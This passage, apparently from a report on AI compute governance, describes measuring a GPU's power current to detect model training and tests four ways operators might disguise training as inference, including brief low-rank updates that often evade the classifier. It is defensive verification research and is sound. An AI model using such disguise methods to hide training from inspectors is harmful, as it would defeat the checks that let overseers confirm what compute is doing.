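An AI inspectorate would lack some of the IAEA's advantages. Border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but Ansari notes that AI chips give no such signal. A count would reveal a missing chip, as it would missing uranium, but not a disabled licence check, because the chip would look and weigh the same. Ansari rates inspection of data centres as possible now, but cites a study that rated the most demanding level of AI auditing, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on hardware samples, as not yet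 feasible.

### Watching a GPU's power supply

An inspector could also monitor a chip from outside, without relying on anything the chip reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether they could tell what a GPU was doing from its electric current. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time, taking about ten million readings a second.

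The experiment used 930 recordings. Some covered 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference (using a finished model) and three kinds of training. The rest covered 25 other conditions, such as sorting data, copying memory and sitting idle. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have been correct 55 per cent of the time.

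Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the GPU briefly draws less current. The difference shows up at low frequencies, and the classifier did almost as well with far fewer readings per second, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and made another 680 recordings. They also retrained the classifier on three of the disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth:

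| Disguise | Training speed lost | Detected by original classifier | Detected after retraining on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimizer update into pieces | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling the work | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training steps with decoy inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing brief LoRA updates with decoy inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

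LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its updates occupied only about 1 per cent of a disguised recording, so they barely affected the averages the classifier used. The researchers added a rule that flags a single deep dip in the current, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. But they wrote the rule after seeing this disguise, so the higher figure does not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar one.

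Every disguise reduced training speed by at least a quarter on the models measured, and the LoRA disguise also limits which parameters the operator can change. These drawbacks could make cheating less attractive even when detection is uncertain. But the experiment used one GPU, and large training runs use thousands. If the classifier mislabelled 3 per cent of recordings, one recording from each of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 300 wrong labels. Repeating the recordings might not help if the classifier mislabelled the same unusual program each time.

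An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari used the GPU's own readings, such as power and temperature, to detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp report that its accuracy averaged 98.2 per cent across 20 disguises, but that it detected only 42.6 per cent of training in the hardest LoRA case. The operator's software supplies the GPU's readings, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but the inspector would have to install it, probably keep somebody on site, and protect it from tampering. A probe is at least simpler to seal than a GPU, and the inspector can replace it.

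### Where inspection cannot help

None of these methods works on a chip that has disappeared. The on-site audits that the Chip Security Act would allow could reveal that a data centre in Malaysia had lost its chips, but an auditor there could not examine chips already in China. Infrared images can show the heat of an undeclared data centre, according to Ansari, but not whether its chips' licence checks still work.

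A state can also keep inspectors out. In June 2024 the IAEA's board called on Iran to restore its approval of several experienced inspectors (IAEA, 2025). In November 2025 the IAEA's director general said that inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the sites that military attacks in June had not damaged, but that full inspections had not resumed. Other governments can treat a refusal as a warning, but they cannot learn from it how many chips someone has altered.

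Advance notice gives an owner time to hide some kinds of cheating. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* says that 183 of the agency's 3,011 field verifications that year, about 6 per cent, were visits under rules allowing entry with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two. With a day's notice, a data centre operator could disconnect fault-injection equipment and reload genuine firmware. Repairing a cut package to match its factory photograph would be much harder.
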